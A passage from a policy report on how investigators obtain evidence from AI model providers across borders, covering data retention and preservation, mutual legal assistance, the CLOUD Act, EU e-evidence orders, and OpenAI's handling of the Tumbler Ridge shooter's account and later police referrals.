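None of these procedures can recover deleted data. The American statute covers only records the provider already has. A USENIX conference slide, *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, notes that such a request "does not apply prospectively". If the ring keeps working after the request, its new messages will be deleted after the usual 30 days unless the authority repeats the request at least every 30 days or the provider keeps copying the account's activity on its own initiative.

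### Working out the time

Let *R* be the number of days the provider keeps a request. Suppose someone discovers the harm *d* days after the request, the notice takes another *s* days to reach the provider, and the provider needs *v* days to find and copy the data. The evidence survives only if *R* is at least *d* + *s* + *v*.

Suppose the ring has the model write a message on day 0, and the customer who loses money notices on day 45. With 30-day deletion, the text has by then been gone for at least 15 days. If the bank takes seven more days to trace the program to the provider, and the provider takes one day to search, *R* has to be at least 53 days. Google's 55 days for the Gemini API would be just enough. Anthropic's two years would also be enough, but only if its software had flagged the message. The 45 and seven days are guesses, because nobody has published how long victims of AI-assisted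 crime usually take to send a notice. Providers could calculate the real figures from the notices they receive.

More evidence survives when the abuse continues. If the ring is still sending messages on day 53, a provider with 30-day deletion still has the logs from day 23 onwards. It cannot show who wrote the message that deceived the first victim, but it can identify the account and show what the account is used for. Short retention harms investigations most when an attack is brief, or when someone uses the model for a week to build a tool and never returns.

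The provider must then keep the preserved data until legal process arrives. If police in C request legal assistance 40 days after the provider preserves the data, and a court order arrives ten months (300 days) after that, the provider must keep the data for 340 days.

| Preservation under | How long it lasts | Position on day 340 |
|---|---|---|
| American request, renewed once | 180 days | Lapsed 160 days earlier |
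| Budapest Convention | At least 60 days, then until B decides on C's request | Preserved, because C sent its request on day 40 |
| European Preservation Order | 60 days, plus 30, and longer if a request for the data follows | Preserved, for the same reason |

The United States is a party to the Budapest Convention, so the first two rows can apply to the same case. The treaty calls for preservation until the request is decided, but the American statute mentions only one 90-day extension, so the preservation period may end before the decision. American authorities can avoid this gap by obtaining the data themselves within 180 days, or the provider can keep the copy voluntarily. A drafter could remove the problem by requiring the provider to preserve the data until the authority reports a decision, and requiring the authority to confirm every six months that it still needs the data.

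The same figures show why preservation is better than very long retention. Without preservation, the provider would have to keep every customer's requests for 393 days to still have the ring's when the order arrives. Preservation lets it keep everyone's requests for 53 days and only the ring's for the remaining 340. If traffic is steady, the provider then stores about one-seventh as much of other customers' text.

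### The case against keeping more

Stored prompts are worth stealing because businesses send models their source code, contracts and patients' records. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. A provider that keeps content for a year instead of 30 days could expose about twelve times as much in such an accident.

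Courts and governments can also demand stored data for purposes unrelated to why the provider kept it. On 13 May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuit. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and content from API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a second judge upheld it. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million stored conversations with identifying details removed.

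During those months, hundreds of millions of people with no part in the dispute could not have their logs deleted. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because the provider kept no logs for them. Privacy advocates see this as the best argument for zero-retention contracts, but it gives fraud victims a reason to worry about them, since even a federal court order could not make those customers' content available.

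The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argues that copying someone's account to preserve it is a seizure, which normally needs a warrant or a real emergency. It says investigators have regularly made American providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts just in case. When a warrant follows, it often arrives much later than 90 days, which suggests that 90 days is too short even for purely domestic cases. A rule for foreign harm can answer part of the ACLU's objection by requiring each request to name an account and an offence, and requiring providers to delete the copy if nothing follows.

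European data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data, so a provider that kept every prompt for a year would have to explain why 60 days was not enough. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that make telecoms companies keep data about everybody. In 2014 it struck down an EU directive that required them to keep such data for between six months and two years, and in 2016 it ruled against national laws that required general retention of traffic and location data.

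Those cases concerned records of who contacted whom, when and where. A law that made AI providers keep everyone's conversations would go further, so it would probably be harder to defend in court. The rulings do not stop a provider from choosing its own retention period, and the court has allowed for narrower laws. In 2020 it accepted general retention of internet addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime, as well as orders to preserve specified data quickly.

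Canada's Bill C-22 focuses on *metadata*, which is roughly non-content data. The law professor Michael Geist reports that the bill's retention and encryption rules may lead the messaging service Signal to leave the country, and government officials have said that such powers could extend to AI services. Signal is designed to hold almost no data about its users, so a retention rule would force it to start collecting some. A company that sells model access already records accounts, payments and usage for billing, so keeping those records longer would be a smaller change. But records of when and from where someone used a chatbot can still reveal a good deal about them.

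### Middle courses

Keeping flagged sessions is worthwhile, but it cannot be the only protection, because it does not help victims whose case the software did not recognise. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 1,000 of them abusive, and its software flags 70 per cent of the abusive sessions and 0.5 per cent of the rest. If the provider kept only flagged sessions, it would keep 5,695, less than 0.6 per cent of the total. But 4,995 of those would belong to honest customers, and 300 abusive sessions would be deleted on the normal schedule. The missed sessions may well include the bank fraud, because a polite message about a blocked card looks like routine business writing.

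A provider could instead keep non-content data for a year and content for a month or two. On day 53 of the example, it could still identify the account behind a request number or part of a key, but it could not search for the wording of a message, which is all that many victims have. The provider could partly fix this by keeping a hash of each answer after deleting the text, so that it could still match an exact copy from a notifier. Changing one word would defeat a simple hash. Hashing also gives only limited privacy, so the provider should protect the hashes as personal data.

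Resellers could keep customers' names while the provider keeps only customer identifiers, so that a thief who breaks into one company gets less data. This fails if the reseller is dishonest, and a small reseller may lose its records. The provider could make record-keeping a condition of resale and test it occasionally by picking an identifier and asking the reseller to show within a day that it can name the customer.

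Preserving data on any credible notice gives the most protection for the privacy lost, provided that the normal retention period is long enough for the data to still exist when the notice arrives. It affects only the accounts that match, and nobody outside the company sees the data until an authority obtains the right to it. A malicious notifier could use it to have a rival's prompts stored, so the provider should preserve data only after finding a match in its own records. It should also set an end date. If no authority has asked for the data after five months, the provider can tell the bank, so that the bank can press the police in C to request it. If there is still no request after six months, the provider can delete the copy.

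## Giving evidence to foreign investigators

By the time police in C ask for evidence, the provider in B may already have cut off the ring and preserved a copy of its requests. The police want the reseller's name, its payment records and the text that the ring sent to the model. If the provider is American, it can probably hand over the name, but handing over the text may be a crime. Getting the text through official channels often takes months.

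### How a request travels through the United States

The official way for foreign investigators to get evidence from a US provider is mutual legal assistance (MLA). A prosecutor in C describes the fraud, lists the data she wants and explains why she believes the provider has it. Her justice ministry sends the request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which had about 150 staff in 2020. The *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the next steps.

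A lawyer at the office checks the request against the treaty and American law. To get content data, the lawyer needs a search warrant, which a judge will issue only on *probable cause*, meaning facts that make it likely the account contains evidence of a crime. Many requests stall at this stage. Some foreign prosecutors assume that an attorney can simply order a company to produce documents, so they leave out facts that an American judge needs. Staff told the auditors that even sophisticated partner countries often must answer at least one round of further questions.

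Once there are enough facts to support a warrant, an FBI agent swears to them in the application, and the FBI serves the warrant on the provider. A court can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about the warrant. The provider sends the data to the FBI, whose contractors remove anything the warrant does not cover, and the Justice Department sends the rest to C. In the bank case, the contractors might have to separate the ring's requests from those of the reseller's honest customers, though few of the contractors can read the language the requests are written in.

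The bank can make this easier by giving the police in C everything its team found. The prosecutor can then quote the ring's instructions to the model in her request instead of asserting that the account probably contains something useful. The provider can help by publishing which of its companies a request should name, which identifiers it can search for and which data it keeps.

### How long it takes

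The best-known estimate comes from a 2013 US review, which put the average for the whole process at about ten months, according to CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy brief by people who had worked on government surveillance policy at Google and Meta. Newer figures cover only parts of the process. The FBI says it used to take 12 to 18 months on average to return results to the Justice Department. After it set up a dedicated unit, the average fell to about four months between late 2016 and May 2020. The FBI's old figure is longer than the 2013 average for the whole process, so at least one of the two must be rough or cover a different mix of requests.

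Meanwhile, requests have increased, and the office opened nearly 70 per cent more cases in the 2020 financial year than in 2014. It considered 120 to 150 cases per lawyer manageable, but 27 of the 28 lawyers on the teams for foreign requests had more than 150 in April 2021. The Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* acknowledges that the office cannot keep up with demand and warns of longer response times.

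A department asking for money has reason to emphasise such problems, but foreign prosecutors complain about them too. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed judges and prosecutors in all EU countries about their experience in 2024. Of the respondents, 73 per cent named the length of the procedure as a main problem with MLA requests to countries outside the EU, compared with 38 per cent for requests within it. The question covered all non-EU countries, not just the United States.

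In the same survey, 41 per cent of respondents had asked a foreign provider for data that was already gone, 16 per cent had made requests but never too late, and the rest had made no such requests that year. Of those who had made requests, 72 per cent were too late at least once.

Important cases can get much more attention than a prosecutor could expect for a fraud against a few hundred bank customers. The Justice Department says it carried out dozens of French requests, covering more than 175 accounts, during the hunt for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates killed two French officials to free him.

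Police have only recently begun to treat AI companies as a source of evidence. In the SIRIUS survey, 8 per cent of the 197 EU police respondents (about 16 officers) listed AI platforms among the services most relevant to their investigations in 2024, up from none the year before. Europol and Eurojust also interviewed 12 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but none was mainly an AI company. The SIRIUS report therefore reveals little about how a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic handles a foreign request.

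### What an American provider may hand over

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer certain communication and computing services to the public from disclosing content data unless an exception applies, such as a warrant from an American court. An order from a court in C normally does not qualify, even if the ring, the bank and all the victims are outside the United States. CSIS notes that breaking such a law can be a felony.

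The brief defends the basic idea with a hypothetical example. If Iran ordered Microsoft to tap a dissident's email account, Microsoft could refuse and truthfully say that American law forbids it to comply. The EU and France also restrict by law what companies may give to foreign governments, so a European AI provider may face similar limits.

The rules for non-content data are looser. The act restricts providers from voluntarily disclosing customer records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal, state or local body. A provider can therefore give the reseller's name to police in C without an American order, if its own policy and other privacy laws allow it. Such direct requests are routine, and 57 per cent of EU police respondents used them more than any other method. The act protects a dissident's writing better than her identity, although a repressive government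 may want only her name and address.

The act's emergency exception uses the same definition of "governmental entity". It lets a provider give such an entity relevant content without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Police in C fall outside the definition, so they would normally ask the FBI to make the request and pass on the answer. The provider must still rule out a forged request before disclosing anything.

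Consent can also remove the need for a warrant. When a thief has used a stolen API key, the account belongs to an innocent business that will probably want to help. If the act treats the API as a computing service, that business can consent to the provider disclosing the thief's requests. The act also doesn't normally stop outsiders from sharing what they have found themselves. Gambit Security could give Mexican prosecutors the prompts it had recovered, while Anthropic would probably have needed a warrant to disclose its own copies.

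### Whether the act covers a model API

Congress wrote the act with email and rented computer time in mind, and it is unsettled whether the act covers a chatbot or a model API. One of the two kinds of service it covers, an *electronic communication service*, lets users send or receive communications. A company does not become one merely by doing business online. In 2005 a federal court held that letting customers book flights through its website did not make the airline JetBlue an electronic communication service. Like those customers, a chatbot user exchanges messages with the company's own software, not with another person.

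A *remote computing service* offers the public computer storage or processing, which describes a model API quite well. But the act protects content held by such a service only if the provider keeps it solely to store or process it for the customer and is not allowed to access it to provide other services. A provider whose terms let it train new models on customers' requests may fail that test. It is less clear whether reading requests to detect abuse has the same effect.

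If the act does not apply, a provider could voluntarily give police in C the ring's requests, subject to its contracts and privacy law. It could also give an authoritarian government a journalist's conversations. OpenAI does not rely on the narrower reading, because its policy is to ask American authorities for a warrant before it discloses content, but it could change that policy. A drafter who wants to protect content should say so explicitly rather than rely on the 1986 definitions.

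### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, created a faster route. It lets the United States sign an agreement with a government that meets standards on human rights and the rule of law. American companies may then answer that country's orders directly, including orders for content. The orders must concern serious crime, must not target Americans or people in the United States, and must not infringe freedom of speech. The agreement removes the American ban on disclosure but does not itself oblige the company to comply.

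*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reported that only Britain and Australia had CLOUD Act agreements with the United States by March 2025. Talks with Canada and the EU were under way, according to CSIS. Mexico, where the attacker used American models to break into public bodies, would have to use mutual legal assistance.

The agreement has barely been tested as a replacement for MLA. Britain sent American providers 20,142 requests in the agreement's first two years, but nearly all were for wiretaps, which are not available through MLA. Only 37 were orders for stored data, the kind of evidence police need in the bank case. Britain also continued to use MLA as often as before.

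A wiretap could still be useful against an active ring, because it would capture the ring's new requests as they arrive. The British government says that information obtained under the agreement contributed to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024. Salgado, a former head of law enforcement and information security at Google, points out that nobody has published how many of the requests made under the agreement produced anything useful.

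### The cybercrime treaties

Countries without a CLOUD Act agreement may still be able to use the Budapest Convention. B's round-the-clock contact point can have data preserved, explain the legal requirements and sometimes help to locate a suspect. It can't normally release the text of the ring's requests without the usual legal process.

The convention's Second Protocol goes further by letting police or prosecutors order a provider in another member state to disclose subscriber information, such as the reseller's name. If the provider refuses or does not answer within 30 days, the investigators have to seek enforcement through the provider's government. The protocol also sets up faster procedures for emergencies, which can cover content. It needs five ratifications to take effect. It was not yet in force when Europol and Eurojust wrote their report, although Eurojust's president expected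 it to be in August 2026. The two agencies call the protocol an important step but note that its deadlines and enforcement are weaker than those of the new EU rules.

The United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is open to many more countries and takes effect after 40 ratifications. States would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object that some governments impose such sentences for criticising the ruler or for same-sex relationships.

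The treaty lets a state refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose of the request is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex, among other things. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. These clauses protect a dissident only if the government receiving the request wants to use them, so they may not help her at all if B is friendly with the government that is looking for her.

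### European Production Orders

The EU rules that have allowed preservation orders since 18 August 2026 also let authorities demand the data itself. As Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* explains, a *European Production Order* goes to the provider's office or legal representative in the EU, which must produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The fines are the same as for preservation orders, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €200 million.

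A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over subscriber data, but a judge or court has to approve an order for content. An order for content also normally requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some offences, including certain frauds and attacks on computers.

The EU's e-evidence rules apply to companies that offer their services in the EU. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) advises that a company can be covered without being incorporated or having servers there, and that parent companies outside the EU are in scope. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) stresses that being technically accessible from the EU is not enough. A provider with no European business may therefore fall outside the rules even if a foreign customer uses its model to defraud thousands of Europeans.

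It is less clear whether the type of service qualifies. Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation* says the obligations apply broadly to communication, domain name and information society services. But Baker McKenzie's doubts about which services the rules cover apply equally to production and preservation orders. A chatbot that saves conversations fits the storage requirement better than the plain API that the fraud ring used. A chatbot that lets several people write in a shared chat may also count as a way for users to communicate with each other.

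The rules normally require police to approach the business that decides how the data is used, which here would probably be the reseller. Police can go directly to the company that processes the data for that business if they cannot identify the business or if approaching it might harm the investigation. Police in C should use that exception if they suspect that the reseller is protecting the ring.

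The Stored Communications Act, a US law, may also forbid an American company from handing over the text that the European order demands. The provider can object within ten days. If the authority insists, a court in the country that issued the order weighs both sides' interests and decides. The large providers that Europol and Eurojust interviewed named this conflict as a concern. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove the conflict.

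### How ready the member states are

The rules depend on national authorities, and not all of them were well prepared. Each member state applies the system through its own courts and prosecutors and sets its own enforcement and penalties (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). Denmark does not take part. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European offices, told Europol and Eurojust that it was setting up a special office to handle the expected volume of requests.

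In late 2025, only 8 per cent of EU police respondents said they were very familiar with the new rules, while 40 per cent did not know them at all. Providers doubted that the shared computer system would be ready and complained that its file-size limit was too low. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-Evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications* reported further problems with deadlines and with differences between national models. All this evidence dates from before the rules began to apply in August, so it shows possible problems but not how many orders have failed since.

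Some providers told Europol and Eurojust that they might stop answering voluntary requests from EU authorities once the new binding orders were available. A Danish officer feared that providers would give less priority to the voluntary requests Denmark relies on.

### What the request counts reveal

AI providers still receive few requests compared with older internet companies. The government requests OpenAI reported for the first half of 2026 total 794. Doubled to approximate a full year, that is about 1 per cent of the 146,671 requests Google received from EU authorities alone in 2024. Google's figure covers all its services, so it does not show how many requests concerned its Gemini models.

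A worldwide total doesn't help a prosecutor judge whether a provider will answer requests from her country. The SIRIUS figures show why a breakdown by country is useful. They cover requests that EU authorities sent to eight companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, in 2024. The companies define success differently, so a request counted as successful may have produced only part of the data.

| Country | Requests | Successful |
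|---|---|---|
| Germany | 140,179 | 79% |
| France | 35,171 | 65% |
| Poland | 34,604 | 75% |
| Spain | 21,816 | 78% |
| Italy | 7,499 | 57% |
| Slovakia | 26 | 42% |
| All EU countries | 303,289 | 76% |

The companies also differed greatly, with Google meeting 83 per cent of requests and Reddit 10 per cent. A low rate can mean that a company protects its users, that it is uncooperative or that police send it poor requests. Common reasons for refusal include naming the wrong company, giving no unique identifier and asking for a "full dump" of data. Providers may also insist on formal legal assistance when the user is outside the requesting country. That would affect police in C, because the ring is in A and the reseller may be in yet another country.

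AI providers should publish the same breakdown by country, along with the reasons for refusal and the median response time. If a country has sent only one or two requests, the provider could combine that country's figures with those of other countries to avoid alerting a suspect.

### The bank's request by three routes

Suppose the prosecutor wants the ring's stored requests from an American provider. In this comparison of the routes, C is first a country with an MLA treaty, then Britain, then an EU member state other than Denmark. The British column describes an overseas production order, a court order for stored data abroad.

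| | MLA | CLOUD Act agreement | European Production Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | About ten months on average in 2013 | Seven days by default | Ten days; eight hours in an emergency |
| Judge who approves it | American | British | In the EU country that issues it |
| Check in another country | Justice Department and American court | None beforehand; the American government can step in if the provider objects | An authority in the EU country where the provider has its office or representative, in some cases |
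| Main grounds for refusal | No probable cause; political offence; threat to free speech or security | Crime not serious enough; target is American or in the United States | Press freedom or legal immunity; clear breach of fundamental rights; in some cases, conduct legal in the provider's EU country |

If C sent all three requests on 1 March, the British answer would be due on about 8 March and the European one on about 11 March. At the old average, the MLA answer would arrive in early January of the following year. These dates exclude the time needed to prepare the requests, and the British and European dates depend on nobody objecting.

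The facts of a case can rule out a route. A reseller incorporated in the United States counts as American, so Britain could not target its account under the agreement and would have to use MLA. A European order has a ten-day deadline, but the American ban on disclosure could lead to a court dispute of unknown length. The order would still be worth sending to get the reseller's name and payment records, because the ban does not apply to them in the same way.

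The European system of review by a second state also has a large gap. *The Use of Electronic Evidence* recounts that EU lawmakers fought over whether the state where the provider is represented should review orders and be able to refuse them. Under the compromise, the issuing authority must notify that state of most orders for content, unless it has reasonable grounds to believe that the crime took place in its own country and that the person whose data it wants lives there. The ring lives in A, so the exception would not apply to the bank fraud. But a local activist would lose the outside review if her own government accused her of a crime at home.

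### Speed and protection

The case for a check outside the requesting country is strongest when that country's courts are weak. A judge in C may approve whatever the government wants, while an American judge has no reason to fear that government. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) discusses how the new European rules shift law enforcement tasks to private companies. A company that has ten days to respond and faces a large fine for refusing has little incentive to defend a customer.

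But most of the ten months under MLA does little to protect the suspect. The request sits waiting for an overworked lawyer, when the same judge could apply the same test in the first week. Delay can also lead governments to look for worse methods. Access Now's *In failing to honor its obligations for international legal assistance* argued that an American backlog of more than 11,000 requests was pushing other countries towards surveillance. CSIS adds that some governments considered forcing companies to store data locally, while others harassed or arrested the companies' employees.

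More staff and better requests would therefore speed up MLA without weakening the check. The American auditors suggested a website explaining to foreign authorities what the law requires. Salgado would require countries with a CLOUD Act agreement to try that agreement before MLA, which would leave more time for other countries' requests.

Faster routes can also be limited in scope. CSIS proposes agreements for countries such as India and Brazil that cover only certain crimes or only agencies with a good record. A provider that objected to a demand could alert its own government at the same time. These limits would suit AI evidence well because an agreement could cover fraud and computer intrusions but exclude offences that consist only of speech.

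When a foreign government asks only for a customer's name, the provider may be the only one checking whether the request is justified. Before it voluntarily identifies the customer, it should compare the allegation with its logs, as it would for a notice from police, and insist on formal legal process if the logs do not show the alleged crime. A provider that has kept no content cannot make this comparison and should also insist on formal process, even though this delays a genuine fraud investigation.

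Suspects may need the provider's records as much as the police do. Someone whose API key the ring stole could face charges in C for messages he never wrote, and the network addresses in the logs might clear him. MLA is a channel between governments, so he would have to persuade the prosecutor to request the logs. The European rules let a suspect or his lawyer request a production order, but only within the limits of national criminal procedure. If police request records for only the days on which the key was in use, the provider should also preserve earlier records, because they may show when a stranger first appeared.

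## Warning foreign police and victims unasked

The police in C can only request evidence of a crime they know about. Sometimes only the provider knows that somebody abroad is in danger. It then has to decide whether to refer the matter to the police there, warn the person at risk, or do neither.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software detected a ChatGPT account breaking the company's rules. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), she had repeatedly described gun violence, and OpenAI's staff discussed whether to call the police. They closed the account without calling the police.

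On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI told the police about the account only after the killings.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that human reviewers had considered a referral in June but had not found "credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company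 found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

The June reviewers were right in one sense, because the attack was more than seven months away and so not imminent. But requiring imminence is a weakness of the test, because a person can be dangerous for months before setting a date, and once an attack is imminent, a report that has to cross a border may arrive too late. It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the police would have found in June and what they would have been allowed to do about it.

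O'Leary dates OpenAI's work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", so the looser test may well have been in use before the attack. Her letter does not mention anyone rechecking accounts that reviewers had decided not to refer under the old test. When a provider lowers its threshold, a duty should require it to review recent cases that fell just short, if it still has the records.

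### The lawsuits

Survivors and relatives are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed new complaints on 2 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026), alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The new cases brought the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province also sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

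OpenAI, though an American company, first argued that the cases belong in the victims' own courts in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the province's courts are best placed to judge questions of local law, policing and mental health care. The victims sued in California, evidently because they expect to do better there.

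The company also denies that it had any duty to warn. In a motion, a fuller version of which became public on 7 December, it rejected the comparison with psychotherapists, who must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that it has used a similar defence over a shooting at Florida State University. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a provider with hundreds of millions of users usually has only text. But the argument is weaker when employees had read the text in an account and found it alarming enough to close the account.

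OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs could cite these numbers to show how many warning signs the company had, though some refusals may have had nothing to do with violence.

No court has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a warning. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs made public. She found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerns secrecy in one set of cases and does not settle whether the act applies to chatbots in general, but it weakens the view that the act prevents a provider from telling foreign police what a user wrote.

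### How a referral reaches foreign police

OpenAI's software flags a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company refers a user to the police if it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Reviewers used to look for planning, but under the new test a user need not have named a target, a method or a time. The test still includes the word "imminent", so if reviewers would now have referred the June account, they must be interpreting that word broadly.

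The provider then has to choose which police force to warn. In Tumbler Ridge this would have been easy, because the user and her victims lived in the same town. If a user in country A threatens someone in country C, the police in C can protect the victim, but only the police in A can reach the user, so both need to know. A user who hides their network address may also appear to be in the wrong country.

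At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI instead told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry, about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) cites a press report that the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's answers. Police should get both sides of a conversation, because the answers can show, for example, that the user and the model were writing a crime story.

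OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals were mistaken.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to the Brazilian case in support. But the man was released on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter began. His case is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest abroad, but it is not evidence about the 200. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

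### What three laws require

| | Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Article 18 of the EU's DSA | American law on child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Disclose its criteria for notifying police, if it has any, and its number of notifications | Promptly inform the authorities | Report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) |
| What it covers | Signs that someone may kill or seriously injure another person | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Apparent abuse material that the company knows about |
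| Who receives the information | A new regulator; the public gets a shorter version | Police or courts of the EU country concerned | NCMEC, which makes it available to police in many countries |
| Must the company search for cases? | No | No | No |

Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2026. Section 17 of House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a service "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The bill does not require a company to notify anyone. Section 58 requires chatbot operators to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to notify, so a company without any could comply by saying it has none.

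The bill would still fill some gaps in OpenAI's figures. Operators would have to state the number of notifications, name each agency they had notified and describe the circumstances. The public version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, section 51 would also require the chatbot to break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This could help a user who is frightened by his own thoughts, but it would not help the target of a user who ignores the advice.

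The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the bill would treat services the same wherever they are based. However, the bill covers only chatbots that the public in Canada can use through a website or app and that can imitate a lasting human relationship. A plain model API would probably fall outside it. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the minimum number of users is still undecided and the maximum fine is the greater of 5 per cent of worldwide revenue and C$20 million. Since the guidelines only recommend notification, failing to call the police would not obviously lead to a fine.

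According to Geist (2026), *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the bill was before a parliamentary committee in November, with hearings planned from the week of the 16th. He quotes an opposition member who said the government itself estimated that setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. The guidelines on calling the police may therefore not exist until 2028, even if Parliament passes the bill early in 2027.

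EU law already requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly give the authorities of the member state concerned all the relevant information it has. That can be the state where the crime is likely to happen, where the suspect is or where the victim is. If the host cannot tell which state is concerned, it must inform the authorities of the member state where it has its EU base, or Europol. This is a sensible way to deal with an uncertain location. However, the duty applies only to hosts, so it may not cover a model API. It also names only authorities within the EU, so a host that learned of a threat in Canada would have no clear instruction to call the Canadian police.

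The American system has the best arrangement for reaching police abroad. A company sends its report to NCMEC, whose staff use network addresses and other details to work out where the user probably is. They then make the report available to police there (in Canada, an RCMP centre for crimes against children), so the company doesn't need to know whom to call in each country. In 2023 NCMEC received about 36 million reports, more than 90 per cent of them about uploads from outside the United States.

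Threats of violence would be harder to handle this way. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and software can recognise copies of known images, but reviewers have to work out whether a conversation about a shooting is a confession, fiction or a joke.

### Whether referrals should be compulsory

Eby wants a single national threshold for reporting. He argued that it would also protect companies from privacy complaints, because they would only be following the law, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). Each company currently sets its own threshold. OpenAI changed its threshold within months, and a user's neighbours have no say in which one applies. A common threshold would also allow a company's compliance to be judged afterwards.

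In the same article, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, warns that police do not have the capacity to receive reports of every suspicion. She thinks police should hear about serious concerns even when the danger is not imminent, but she finds it very hard to write a rule requiring this without bringing in more reports than police can handle. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition.

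Experience with child abuse reports supports her warning. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that NCMEC's reports overwhelmed American police, who struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger. Penalties for failing to report can worsen the overload. American banks, which risk fines if they don't report suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in one year.

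Privacy is the other main objection. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they have never mentioned to a doctor, and some may stop if they expect a visit from the police. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. If a law forces companies to search conversations for the police, courts may treat the companies as agents of the state and exclude the evidence they find. This is one reason the American law does not require providers to search.

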